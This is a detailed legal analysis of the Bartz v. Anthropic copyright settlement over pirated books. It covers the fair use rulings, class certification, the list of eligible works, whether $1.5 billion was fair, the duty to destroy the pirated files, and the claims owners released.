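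It is less clear whether Alsup had finally decided the piracy question, which is why the Guild and the court's notice to owners describe it differently. He wrote that every factor counted against the pirated library and that it was not justified. He then announced a trial on the pirated copies "and the resulting damages", which suggests that only the amount remained to be decided. But the only motion before him was Anthropic's, and on this question he formally did no more than deny it, accepting the authors' version of the facts to do so. He noted that if the authors had asked for judgment in their favour, he would have had to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour instead. The notice's more cautious description is therefore safer, although Anthropic would have had to persuade a jury of a very different account of the library.

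### A second opinion on piracy

Chhabria was stricter than Alsup about training and more lenient about piracy. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) listed the treatment of piracy, the student analogy and market harm among the main differences between the two rulings.

Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books. Chhabria agreed that downloading a book and training on it are different uses, but he held that a court must judge the download by its ultimate purpose, and he cited Alsup's order as a ruling that went the other way. He wrote that it "begs the question" to say a download can't be fair use because it is piracy, since the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was lawful. For example, it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library to write an article about pirate libraries. He thought the loss of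 a sale when an AI company downloads a book instead of buying it was too small to outweigh such a transformative use.

He treated the source of the books as relevant. Meta's downloads would count against it if they had helped the pirate libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising income, but the authors had no evidence of this. Their separate claim that Meta had uploaded books to others while downloading them was still undecided when he ruled.

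Some of the disagreement comes from the facts. The plaintiffs in Chhabria's case could not show that Meta had downloaded books for anything other than training and related tests. Alsup had evidence that Anthropic kept a general-purpose library, so Anthropic might have struggled before Chhabria too. But when a developer downloads a book for training and uses it only for that, Chhabria leans toward excusing the download, while Alsup leans against it.

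The Copyright Office took a position between them, saying that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use without settling the question. It also said that building a training library from pirated collections harms the market for access to those works, which is close to Alsup's view of the library. As an example of copying that is unlikely to be fair, it described a developer that takes expressive works from pirate sources and uses them to produce unrestricted content that competes with the originals, when licences are reasonably available.

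### Whom the ruling binds

Alsup's ruling on training binds only Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, along with the two authors' companies, because Anthropic sought a ruling early. Chhabria, whose case followed the same sequence, explained that a defendant who does this may win before facing the expense of a class action, but the win counts only against the people named in the suit. Everyone else in the proposed class can still sue on the same claims.

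The authors' lawyers proposed two classes in *Bartz*, one for pirated books and one for books that Anthropic had bought, scanned and used for training. Alsup certified a class only for the piracy. The settlement covered hundreds of thousands of books, but the only owners a court ruled against on training were the three authors who sued.

The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it comes from a trial court. They may follow it if they find it convincing, but even a judge in the same court could disagree, as Chhabria did within two days. An appeals court could have set a rule for the whole region, and the Guild said it had "no doubt" that one would reverse Alsup on training. The settlement ended the case before any appeal of the order, so no higher court has approved or rejected his reasoning.

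The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, was more relaxed about the ruling in an NPR interview than the Guild was in its written response. She said its impact on book authors was "actually quite good", because the piracy claims came with high statutory damages for each book (Michigan Public, 2025).

Anthropic has described the law more broadly than the ruling supports. After the court approved the settlement, the company's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told NPR that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", according to WNYC. The ruling came from one trial judge and covered three authors' books, in a case where nobody claimed that the model's output had infringed copyright. Chhabria, who also ruled for the AI company in his case, thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would usually be illegal, though neither judge's view binds other courts.

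## How did seven million copies become 482,460 eligible works?

About three million of the seven million files that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi were duplicates. Most of the other books were ineligible because they were never registered with the US Copyright Office or were registered too late. Alsup set the registration rules on 17 July 2025, when he turned the three authors' lawsuit into a class action. Lawyers and experts then checked the files against those rules and found 482,460 eligible works.

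### Which books Alsup let into the class action

The authors' lawyers proposed two versions of their class for pirated books, one based on Books3 and the other on LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup certified only the LibGen and PiLiMi version and rejected the separate class they proposed for scanned print books.

In a class action for damages, the questions that members share must outweigh those that differ between members. Anthropic argued that they didn't, because someone would have to work out, book by book, what it had downloaded and who owned the rights. Alsup disagreed, and in his order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California he called the lawsuit "the classic case for certification".

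He relied heavily on the catalogues that Anthropic had downloaded with the books. Anthropic's expert had read 13,733 complaints from LibGen users, roughly one for every 400 books, but could not produce a single partial book from Anthropic's LibGen files. He found some files with no book in them and some where the catalogue named the wrong book, but he identified the right book in each mismatch he found.

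The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed identifying books by their text instead of the catalogue. Software would split a known book into sentences, discard those under ten words because short phrases appear in many books, and calculate a hash for each of the rest. It would do the same with an unidentified file and compare the hashes. Matches throughout the file would mean it was the same book, while a cluster might be a quotation in a different book. A person could review doubtful cases. Zhao had already found the named plaintiffs' books in LibGen this way.

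Books3 was harder to sort because its only labels were filenames. The file for *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*, for example, was called "math". Even a filename with a title and an author might not be enough, since an annotated classic can have several editions with separate copyrights. The collection also had 1,284 empty files and about 3,750 that held only part of a book. Alsup thought there might be a faster way to identify the books, but the lawyers had had plenty of time to find one, and waiting longer would hurt the copyright owners of books in the other two collections.

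Books3 therefore dropped out for lack of proof, not because Anthropic had a stronger defense for copying it. Even a named plaintiff, Johnson, lost a book this way, because *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appears only under Books3 in the court's list of the plaintiffs' pirated books.

Alsup had already ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan books and train on the scans. There was some evidence that Anthropic had copied the scanned books for other purposes, but he found it too patchy to support a class.

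Anthropic also argued that authors didn't need a class action. Its lawyer Douglas Winthrop said statutory damages were meant "to give litigation value to each individual case", according to the Daily Journal. A few owners, including Gilbert, later sued on their own, but Alsup was probably right that most never would have. He also refused to count the enormous potential damages against certification, because the appeals court had ruled that judges may not.

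### Anthropic's request to the appeals court

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the certification immediately. A party normally has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but Rule 23(f) of the federal court rules lets an appeals court review a certification order early if it chooses.

In its brief, quoted by Law360, Anthropic said Alsup had "rushed to certify a massive class" without a reliable way to identify its members or decide their claims. It also accused him of deciding questions that belonged at trial. This last complaint had some merit, because Alsup wrote in the certification order that his fair use ruling made clear that Anthropic "is liable for all pirated copies", although formally he had only refused to rule in the company's favour. In October 2025 he put it more carefully, saying that the pirated library was not fair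 use "at least not on the summary judgment record".

When the two sides settled in August 2025, they had filed their arguments with the Ninth Circuit, but the court had not yet said whether it would hear the appeal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later counted the request to appeal among the risks that made settling reasonable for the owners. If the Ninth Circuit had rejected the class, the owners could only have sued separately.

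### What a book needed to qualify

The class consists of the legal and beneficial owners of the right to reproduce a qualifying book. Anthropic's directors, officers and employees, staff of federal agencies and staff of the district court cannot be members. A book qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Anthropic downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It has an ISBN or an ASIN, the number Amazon gives to each item it sells.
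- Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
- Its owner registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of first publication.

The lawyers could use an ISBN or ASIN to match a pirated file to a copyright registration. An ISBN normally identifies a single edition, while several editions can share the same title and author. Publishers have used ISBNs only since 1970, and Amazon introduced ASINs in the 1990s, so requiring one of these identifiers also removed some older books whose registrations would have been hard to find.

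An author owns the copyright in a book from the moment of writing it and doesn't have to register it. But registration brings two advantages in a US court, and Alsup wanted every class member to have both.

Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner who registers only after the copying has begun cannot get statutory damages, unless the registration came within three months of first publication. Including such owners in the class would have required calculating the actual loss for each of their books. It would also have divided the class between people who wanted a large sum per book and people who could claim only their actual losses. Because everyone in the class could ask for statutory damages, Alsup saw no such conflict.

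The other advantage of registration is that it makes a copyright easier to prove in court. If the owner registers within five years of first publication, section 410(c) requires a court to presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, including the author, claimant and publication date, are true. The authors' lawyers could therefore have relied on certificates at trial instead of calling witnesses about each book. Anthropic could still have tried to show that a certificate was wrong, since the Copyright Office does not check every detail.

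### Three books against the conditions

Bartz's thriller *The Herd* is one of the eligible works. It was published in 2020, and its copyright registration took effect that year, before Anthropic downloaded the book from LibGen in 2021 and from PiLiMi in 2022. The two pirated copies count as one work.

A self-published novel that Anthropic took from LibGen is ineligible if its author never registered the copyright, even if it has an ASIN, has been on sale at Amazon since 2018 and has sold many copies. Alsup expected some self-published authors to be excluded for this reason.

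The timing matters most for a book registered late. Suppose a publisher brought out a history book in March 2019, Anthropic downloaded it from PiLiMi in July 2022, and the publisher registered it in March 2023. Registration came four years after publication, soon enough for a court to trust the certificate. But the book is ineligible because registration came after the download and long after the three-month grace period. If the publisher had registered it in March 2022, it would have qualified.

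A book published in 2010 and registered in 2017 would also be ineligible. It was registered years before Anthropic downloaded it, but after the five-year limit had passed.

The registration cut-off depends on where Anthropic got the file. The Authors Guild gives authors a single date, 10 August 2022. But under the definition's wording, a book that Anthropic took only from LibGen had to be registered by the time of that download in mid-2021, unless the three-month rule applied.

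### How the lawyers built the list

Alsup certified the class on condition that the authors' lawyers filed a complete list of the books by 1 September 2025. He ordered Anthropic to hand over its information on titles, authors and publishers a month before that deadline. The list had to serve as a mailing list for owners and as evidence at trial, so the lawyers had to leave out empty files and correct titles that the pirate catalogues had got wrong.

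Anthropic gave the lawyers all seven million files. The lawyers and their experts extracted ISBNs from the text of the books and from the pirate libraries' records. They looked up those numbers in two book-industry databases, Bowker and ISBNdb, and compared the results with Copyright Office records. People checked many of the matches by hand. The settlement website's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that a listed book may have other ISBNs the list doesn't show, because a hardback and an ebook have different numbers. This generally doesn't affect an owner's right to claim, because the list identifies each work by its copyright registration number.

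The lawyers gave rough figures in a notice to copyright owners approved by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. After they removed duplicates, about four million works remained. Some 2.5 million of these were in languages other than English, and most of those had no US copyright registration. Many of the 1.5 million English works were also unregistered, and others were registered too late to qualify. The lawyers also removed damaged and incomplete files.

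The final list contains about 12 per cent of the distinct works. Even if every listed book were in English, about two-thirds of the distinct English-language works would not have qualified. The notice doesn't show how many works failed each condition, so it is impossible to say how many were excluded only because of late registration.

Many authors first learned that Anthropic might have their books from *The Atlantic*'s LibGen search tool, but then could not find those books on the settlement's list. The tool used LibGen's records from 2025, nearly four years after Anthropic's download, and LibGen had added many books in between. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement*, from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), adds that some of Anthropic's attempted downloads failed.

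### Why the judge closed the list

The parties settled before the list of books was ready. On 8 September 2025, one of the authors' lawyers, Justin Nelson, told Alsup that the list had about 465,000 books. Fortune (2025) reported that Alsup wanted firmer assurances that the number would not grow, because he didn't want Anthropic to face more lawsuits "coming out of the woodwork". He demanded a "drop-dead list". *Shocker* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces his order, which set the deadline at noon on 15 September.

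The lawyers made some corrections after that. On 23 September, *More Anthropic Settlement Documents and Answers Take Shape* (Cader, 2025) reported the final total of 482,460 works, slightly below the 500,000 the lawyers had expected. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work above 500,000.

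Alsup then added a sentence to the class definition: "only works included on the Works List are in the Class." He explained why in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). A book might meet every other condition but be left off the list by mistake, and its owners might never hear about the settlement. If they later sued, it would be unclear whether they had already given up their claims. The added sentence settles this by excluding omitted books from the class, so their owners get no payment but keep their rights.

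Closing the list also helped people whose books were on it. Anthropic agreed, for the settlement only, that every listed book met the conditions on downloading, publication and registration, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. At a trial, Anthropic could have challenged the registrations one by one.

Alsup also changed "publication" to "first publication" in the definition. This made clear that a new edition of an old book does not restart the time limits.

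### Authors without a registration

Authors outside the United States could join the class, but most countries do not require authors to register a copyright, so few had a reason to register in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's blog post *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that foreign owners can bring an ordinary copyright claim without a US registration and need one only to ask for statutory damages. Several Italian publishers asked the court to add their books, and it refused.

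The class covers the right to reproduce the book that Anthropic downloaded, and the notice excludes companies that own only the right to make a new work from it, such as foreign publishers with translation rights. Alsup had likewise treated the Czech and Italian translation rights to Graeber's *The Good Nurse* as irrelevant to the case.

Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a guide from a site that warns authors about bad deals, says the settlement has "significant unfairness at its heart" because Anthropic violated the rights of unregistered authors just as thoroughly. That is hard to dispute as a description of the harm. But Congress set the rule on statutory damages, and the prospect of those damages gave the authors' lawyers their bargaining power. An owner who had to prove the loss from one pirated copy could not have expected anything close to $3,000.

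Some authors had more reason to feel let down because their publishers had promised to register their books and never did. *Copyright, Publishers, and Your Anthropic Payout*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes an academic whose book had been out for several years without being registered. It puts her loss at around $3,000, which is probably too high, since she would have had to pay her share of the lawyers' fees and might have had to split the money with her publisher. The publisher may have lost its share too.

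Macmillan, one of the largest US publishers, told authors and agents who asked about missing registrations that "this was largely our mistake", and promised to "make you whole" financially if a book had missed the settlement for that reason. Cader (2025) reported the offer in *Authors Have Questions* on 15 September, the day the list was due. Writer Beware quoted the statement the following April in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) and knew of no other publisher that had made a similar promise.

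The Authors Guild says authors with other publishers may be able to sue for breach of contract if the contract required the publisher to register the book. They first have to find out that the publisher failed to register it, and the publishing journalist Jane Friedman points out that neither the class's lawyers nor the publisher was likely to tell them. In *Anthropic Settlement*, the Guild asks affected authors to report their cases, because nobody knows how many books publishers failed to register.

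## Was $1.5 billion a fair price?

The settlement works out at about $3,100 for each listed work, before costs and fees. At the trial Alsup had set for 1 December 2025, the owners could have won anything from nothing to $150,000 a work. Whether the price was fair depends on how likely each result was and how much Anthropic could have paid.

### What a trial could have cost

The Copyright Act normally sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum drops to $200 if the infringer proves that it reasonably believed it was doing nothing unlawful (innocent infringement). The table multiplies these figures by the 482,460 works on the list.

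| Amount per work | What it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is a little over four times the ordinary minimum and about 2 per cent of the maximum. (The July 2026 approval order calls $750 the minimum for wilful infringement. That is true only in the sense that wilfulness raises the ceiling and leaves the floor where it was.)

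Much larger figures circulated in the summer of 2025. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* (2025) noted that an award could technically exceed $1 trillion, which would require about seven million works at $150,000 each. Anthropic told the appeals court that it faced hundreds of billions. *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, still used that figure in July 2026. But the final list of works was far shorter, so a jury could have awarded at most $72.4 billion.

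Nobody could predict how much a jury would award within the range. Fortune's *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in business-ending damages* (2025) reported that Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought $1 billion to $3 billion was possible if the class covered just 100,000 works. That is $10,000 to $30,000 a work, or $4.8 billion to $14.5 billion for the final list. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks stay of class action suit by Bartz book authors* (2025) reported simulations run on two chatbots, which put the chance of an award of at least $1 billion at 95 per cent. The simulations are a poor guide, because they also put the chance of the award reaching $100 billion at roughly 10 to 14 per cent, which was impossible given the number of works on the final list.

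### Why Anthropic settled

Anthropic spent July and August 2025 trying to avoid the December trial. It asked Alsup for permission to appeal the part of his fair use order that went against it, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class, and asked for a pause in the meantime. In its motion for the pause, Anthropic (2025) warned of "business-threatening" damages and called itself the smallest of the companies facing such lawsuits. It said the size of the possible award put it under pressure to settle regardless of the merits. The Ninth Circuit usually took about three months to decide whether to hear this kind of appeal, so its answer might have come too late to stop the trial.

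Losing the trial would have caused trouble for Anthropic well before any appeal was decided. A defendant that wants to appeal without paying first normally has to post a bond guaranteeing payment if the appeal fails. Anthropic said it was operating at a loss and might be unable to post one, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). The authors replied that an agreement to cap the bond at $5 billion undercut this claim, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici’s Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). The cap helped, but $5 billion was still more than the $3.5 billion Anthropic had raised in its March 2025 funding round. That round valued the company at $61.5 billion, less than the maximum award for the books on the final list.

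Alsup refused the pause on 11 August in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He called Anthropic's fears a "doomsday calculation" that assumed it would lose badly at every stage. He wrote that the jury might still clear the company completely, but if Anthropic lost big, it would be because "what it did wrong was also big". He also denied Anthropic's suggestion that he was rushing the case so he could retire. He hoped to step back around the end of the year, but he had set the trial date at the start of the case and never moved it.

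Anthropic had reason to settle even if it didn't believe the worst-case figure. The authors' lawyers would have shown a jury its staff's messages about the pirate libraries. Even an award of $10,000 a work, a third of the ordinary maximum, would have cost the company $4.8 billion.

Some authors thought the pressure was bad for everyone. Authors Alliance (2025), a group whose members include supporters of fair use and open access, asked the Ninth Circuit to take the appeal. It argued that with tens of billions of dollars at stake, certifying the class would keep courts from ever properly resolving the legal questions. That happened in this case, though other AI companies are still litigating the same questions.

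### Why the owners settled

In his opinion preliminarily approving the settlement, Judge Alsup wrote that the owners had "a strong case on the downloading" but that success was not certain. He intended to have a jury decide what Anthropic had done with the pirated books, then rule on fair use himself based on those findings. If he had ruled for Anthropic, the owners would have received nothing. Even if he had ruled for the owners, the appeals court would have considered fair use afresh, and Chhabria's decision in the Meta case shows that a judge could take a more forgiving view of the downloads.

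The owners might also have lost their status as a class, which would have left each of them to sue alone. Anthropic's request for an appeal was pending at the Ninth Circuit, along with an emergency request to halt the trial. Alsup could also have broken up the class himself if disputes over who owned the books had become unmanageable, though he thought this unlikely.

Even a huge win carried risks. A judge can reduce an award that goes far beyond the evidence. Due process under the US Constitution also limits how far a penalty can exceed the harm, and a sum that seems reasonable for one book may seem excessive when multiplied by nearly half a million. In her approval order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín quoted a judge in a Facebook privacy case who warned that a multi-billion-dollar verdict "could create its own major risk for the class".

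The largest previous award of statutory damages shows the problem of delay. In 2019 a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay record companies $1 billion over about 10,000 songs. An appeals court set the award aside in 2024 because it had rejected one of the grounds for holding Cox liable, not because the sum was too large.

Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the class's lawyers, played up these dangers in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). They had a reason to, since they would be paid only if the deal went through. Still, losing on fair use was a serious possibility, and no one could have ruled out several years of appeals.

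### How the answer depends on the odds

One way to compare a guaranteed payment with a gamble is to work out the gamble's expected value by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding up the answers. The example below uses made-up odds.

Suppose a cautious owner sees a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing at trial, a 35 per cent chance of $750 a work and a 15 per cent chance of $10,000. The expected value of a trial is then 0.35 × $750 + 0.15 × $10,000, or about $1,760 a work, so this owner should be very happy with $3,100.

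A more confident owner might estimate a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing, a 30 per cent chance of $750, a 30 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $30,000. The expected value would then be $6,225, about twice the settlement.

Neither owner's view is absurd, and they disagree mainly about how likely a large award is. An award of $750 a work would have been less than the settlement. For a trial to be worth as much as the settlement on average, the owners needed about a 31 per cent chance of winning and keeping $10,000 a work, or about a 10 per cent chance if the award was $30,000.

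The confident owner's figure also assumes that Anthropic could pay the full award, which at $30,000 a work would have come to $14.5 billion. If the company could have paid only $5 billion, the award would have been worth about $10,400 a work, and the expected value would fall to roughly $4,260. Waiting several years for the money would lower it further. I would be wary of anyone who called the settlement clearly too low or clearly generous without saying what odds they were assuming.

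### From mediation to preliminary approval

Judges often discourage settlement talks in a proposed class action until they have certified the class. Alsup allowed talks early, on 23 May 2025, and Anthropic later complained to the Ninth Circuit that he had departed from the usual practice. The two sides hired a mediator and met several times over the following days without reaching a deal.

The two sides tried again in August with a second mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips. By then Alsup had ruled on fair use, certified the class and refused to pause the case. On 25 August the two sides signed a binding term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal. Alsup was due to hear Anthropic's request to appeal the fair use order three days later.

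Because the list of works was unfinished, the parties agreed on $1.5 billion for up to 500,000 works and another $3,000 for each work above that, so a longer list would not dilute the payments. A shorter list did not reduce the total, which is why 482,460 works get about $3,100 each instead of $3,000. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser point out that Anthropic could have settled the claims over more than 17,000 additional works at no extra cost by adding them to the list, but did not. The firms take this as a sign that the list was nearly complete.

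The parties signed the full agreement on 5 September, and Alsup attacked it at a hearing three days later. He said he felt "misled" and feared that lawyers would force a deal "down the throat of authors", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025). He objected to the process, not the price. Besides the missing list, he wanted to see a claim form and know how owners would hear about the deal and who would settle their disputes. Maria Pallante, the head of the Association of American Publishers, said the court had shown "a lack of understanding of how the publishing industry works".

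Alsup sent the parties 34 questions, and they replied with 53 pages of answers and a plan for dividing the money. On 25 September he asked the authors' lawyer, Justin Nelson, to justify the $3,000. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reports that Nelson called the deal a "home run settlement" and described the risks of a trial. Alsup granted preliminary approval that day. He called the settlement fair, then added, "At least it meets the preliminary approval standard", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge grants preliminary approval of $1.5B Anthropic AI copyright case*.

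### The objection that it was too low

About twenty people told the court that the amount was too small. Some compared it with the $150,000 maximum or said that the piracy had cost them more than $3,000. Others argued that Anthropic had gained more from the books than it was paying and that the amount would not deter such rich companies.

Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections in July 2026, saying the objectors had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". An owner who wanted to try for the maximum could have opted out and sued. The class's lawyers also cited a privacy settlement in which a judge had approved payments of $10 to $39 although the law allowed $5,000. Those payments were less than 1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 2 per cent in the Anthropic settlement.

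Alsup had answered the same objection the previous September. He noted that Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used book for $1 and scanned it, and said that "$3,000 is way more than that". This comparison is reasonable as a measure of what an author lost, but less convincing as a prediction of the verdict, because a jury awarding statutory damages could not have gone below $200 a work. Jurors might have stayed near that minimum because of the price of a used book.

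His written opinion relied on a better comparison, a study by Benjamin Brady, Roy Germano and Christopher Sprigman, which found that the most common award in copyright cases was $750 a work. The study covers only cases that copyright owners won, so it leaves out those who sued and got nothing. On the other hand, the most common award is not the average, and few of those defendants are likely to have copied millions of books.

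Alsup also compared the deal with the Google Books settlement. Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning library books, and in 2011 Judge Denny Chin in New York rejected their agreement, which would have released claims over Google's future conduct. Alsup wrote that the Anthropic payment was about ten times the most that deal had offered per book. This makes the Anthropic settlement look a little better than it was, because Google had also promised owners a share of future revenue. But the outcome of the Google case supports his point about risk. The case went on for years (Publishers Weekly, *Opening Shots*, 2025), and in the end Google won on fair use and the owners got nothing.

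The objectors had a stronger argument about Anthropic's wealth. On 2 September 2025, three days before the terms became public, the company announced it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was about 12 per cent of the new money and 0.8 per cent of the valuation. Although a valuation is not cash, Anthropic could have paid more than $1.5 billion after that round, especially as the agreement let it pay in instalments.

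That does not make the deal unfair to the owners, and the judges had to decide only whether it was fair to them, not whether it punished Anthropic enough. The deal was a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because the owners of most of the books Anthropic took received nothing. Even so, $1.5 billion spread over all of the about four million different works comes to about $375 each, many times what Anthropic would have paid for second-hand copies.

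## What must Anthropic destroy, and which claims did owners give up?

In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), signed that September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi. In return, the owners of the listed works gave up their claims over how the company had acquired and used those works up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic did not have to delete any commercial model, and the owners did not give it permission to use their books again.

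### Which files have to go

Paragraph 2.2 of the agreement covers the original files of all works that Anthropic downloaded from the two pirate libraries, and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". The quoted phrase includes any training copies that engineers made from pirated files, even cleaned and tokenised versions.

The duty to destroy extends beyond the 482,460 listed works. The clause is not limited to class members' books, although both judges described it that way, so it also covers books whose owners never registered them and will receive no money. Those owners are not parties to the agreement and probably could not enforce it.

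Anthropic keeps its scans of print books and any copies it made from them. The clause also doesn't cover copies from Books3. Anthropic therefore has to destroy three of the five known library copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, the ones from LibGen and PiLiMi. It can keep the scan, and the settlement doesn't require it to delete the Books3 copy.

Anthropic must destroy a pirated file even when it can keep a scan of the same book. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild called the deletion "hugely important". She said it stops the company from using the datasets again by mistake. She also said that Anthropic was prohibited from using them again. The agreement doesn't separately ban reuse, but it doesn't permit it either, so any new use would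 expose the company to new claims.

Copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, so the owners might have won a similar order at trial. Under the settlement, they got one without having to prove infringement.

### Has Anthropic destroyed them?

Anthropic had 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files and send the class's lawyers written confirmation. Martínez-Olguín entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, which put the deadline at 19 August. The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to publish the confirmation, file it with the court or let an outside expert check its computers. The owners are mostly relying on the company's word, although the court kept the power to enforce the settlement.

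It is unclear whether Anthropic has sent the confirmation. The notes on current status and next steps on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website cover only the court's approval and the payments. The two sides must report to the court after most of the money has been paid. The judge asked them to discuss any problems in running the settlement, so the report may mention the files.

Anthropic may have a lawful reason for delay. Paragraph 2.2 does not require it to do anything that conflicts with its "existing legal preservation obligation" or a court order. A company facing a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and others suing Anthropic want these files. On 8 September 2025, three days after the parties signed the agreement, a magistrate judge ordered the company to give a group of music publishers the text and catalogue data of both datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate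 judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The parties knew about that case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, when they signed. One of the law firms that represented publishers' interests in the settlement was also working on the music case, and the agreement expressly acknowledges that the case may continue.

Gilbert's suit and the newer music publishers' suit came later, so the word "existing" arguably excludes them, but a private agreement can't cancel a company's duty to preserve evidence in someone else's case. Owners who are suing on their own may also want Anthropic to keep the files, which are the best proof that it had a particular book. None of this shows that Anthropic delayed the destruction.

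The output filter is harder to explain. The last day for destroying the files was 19 August 2026. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic filed its answer to Gilbert that day, confirming that the filter still used LibGen text. If the filter stores the text itself, it contains copies that come from the torrented files. A duty to preserve evidence would justify keeping those copies in storage, but it doesn't obviously justify using them in a product, and paragraph 2.2 has no exception for filters.

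### Why the models survive

Paragraph 2.2 does not mention AI models. If a trained model contains compressed copies of its training books, as the authors had argued, a model trained on pirated files would be a copy that originates from those files, and Anthropic would have to destroy it.

The argument wouldn't apply to the commercial versions of Claude if Anthropic is right that it trained none of them on these files. It might apply to the company's early research models, but neither Alsup nor the agreement settled whether a model contains copies of the books it was trained on.

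A trial probably would not have led to the deletion of Claude, because the court could have ordered the destruction only of infringing copies. If the owners had won their piracy claims, a judge could have ordered Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies in its library, but would have had little basis for ordering it to delete models that Alsup had treated as lawful in his fair use ruling.

### Did Claude learn from the pirated books?

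News reports often assume that Anthropic trained Claude on pirated books. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company was paying authors "after using pirated copies of their works to train its Claude chatbot". The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) more cautiously describes the case as one about unauthorised use of books in "AI training and development", without naming Claude.

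In paragraph 3.1 of the agreement, Anthropic "represents" that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any language model it had released commercially. A representation is a formal statement of fact that the other side can rely on. The class's lawyers repeated it in their announcement of the deal, where Lieff Cabraser also wrote of AI developers who torrented books "to train AI models". Both statements can be true because Anthropic trained some models that it never sold.

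The court record supports part of the news accounts. In his October 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup wrote that Anthropic had made further copies of some of the pirated books to train language models. Anthropic's own account of its research runs is consistent with this. The record doesn't establish that any of those models became a version of Claude that the public could use. The Associated Press stated this as fact, but no court had found it. Anthropic denies it, and the settlement removed the need for a trial where the authors' lawyers could have challenged the denial.

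Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out that Claude trained on a particular author's book. It doesn't mention Books3, so it leaves open whether a commercial model learned from that pirated collection. It also covers particular files, not titles. Anthropic bought and scanned many of the books it had pirated, and a model trained on those scans would have learned from the same books without using either dataset.

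The agreement sets no penalty if the statement is false. The owners also waived a California rule that normally protects people from giving up claims they don't know about. An owner who later found evidence against Anthropic could still ask the court to enforce the agreement, but might struggle to revive the original claims.

### What the owners gave up

Alsup certified the class only for the piracy claims, but the release is broader. Under paragraph 1.29, owners gave up claims over Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning, keeping and use of the listed works. "Use" includes training, research, and developing and producing AI models and related products. Alsup summed this up as everything "broadly related to past AI inputs".

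Giving up claims over past training mattered most for the owners who had never sued, because Alsup's fair use ruling did not bind them. They received no separate payment for those claims, which are hard to value because Chhabria might have accepted a claim that Alsup would have rejected. Anthropic had little reason to pay $1.5 billion and remain open to training suits over the same books.

The release also covers "uploading and seeding", so the owner of a listed book can't bring a claim, as the music publishers did, that Anthropic shared pirated books with other BitTorrent users.

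The release protects Anthropic, its subsidiaries, and their principals, employees and representatives, including Mann and Amodei. It doesn't protect anyone else, so an owner can still sue another AI developer that downloaded the same book.

Owners keep their claims over books that are not on the settlement list. The notice approved by the US District Court for the Northern District of California states this explicitly for unlisted books that Anthropic took from Books3 or scanned. For a listed book, the release covers past scanning as well as the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads.

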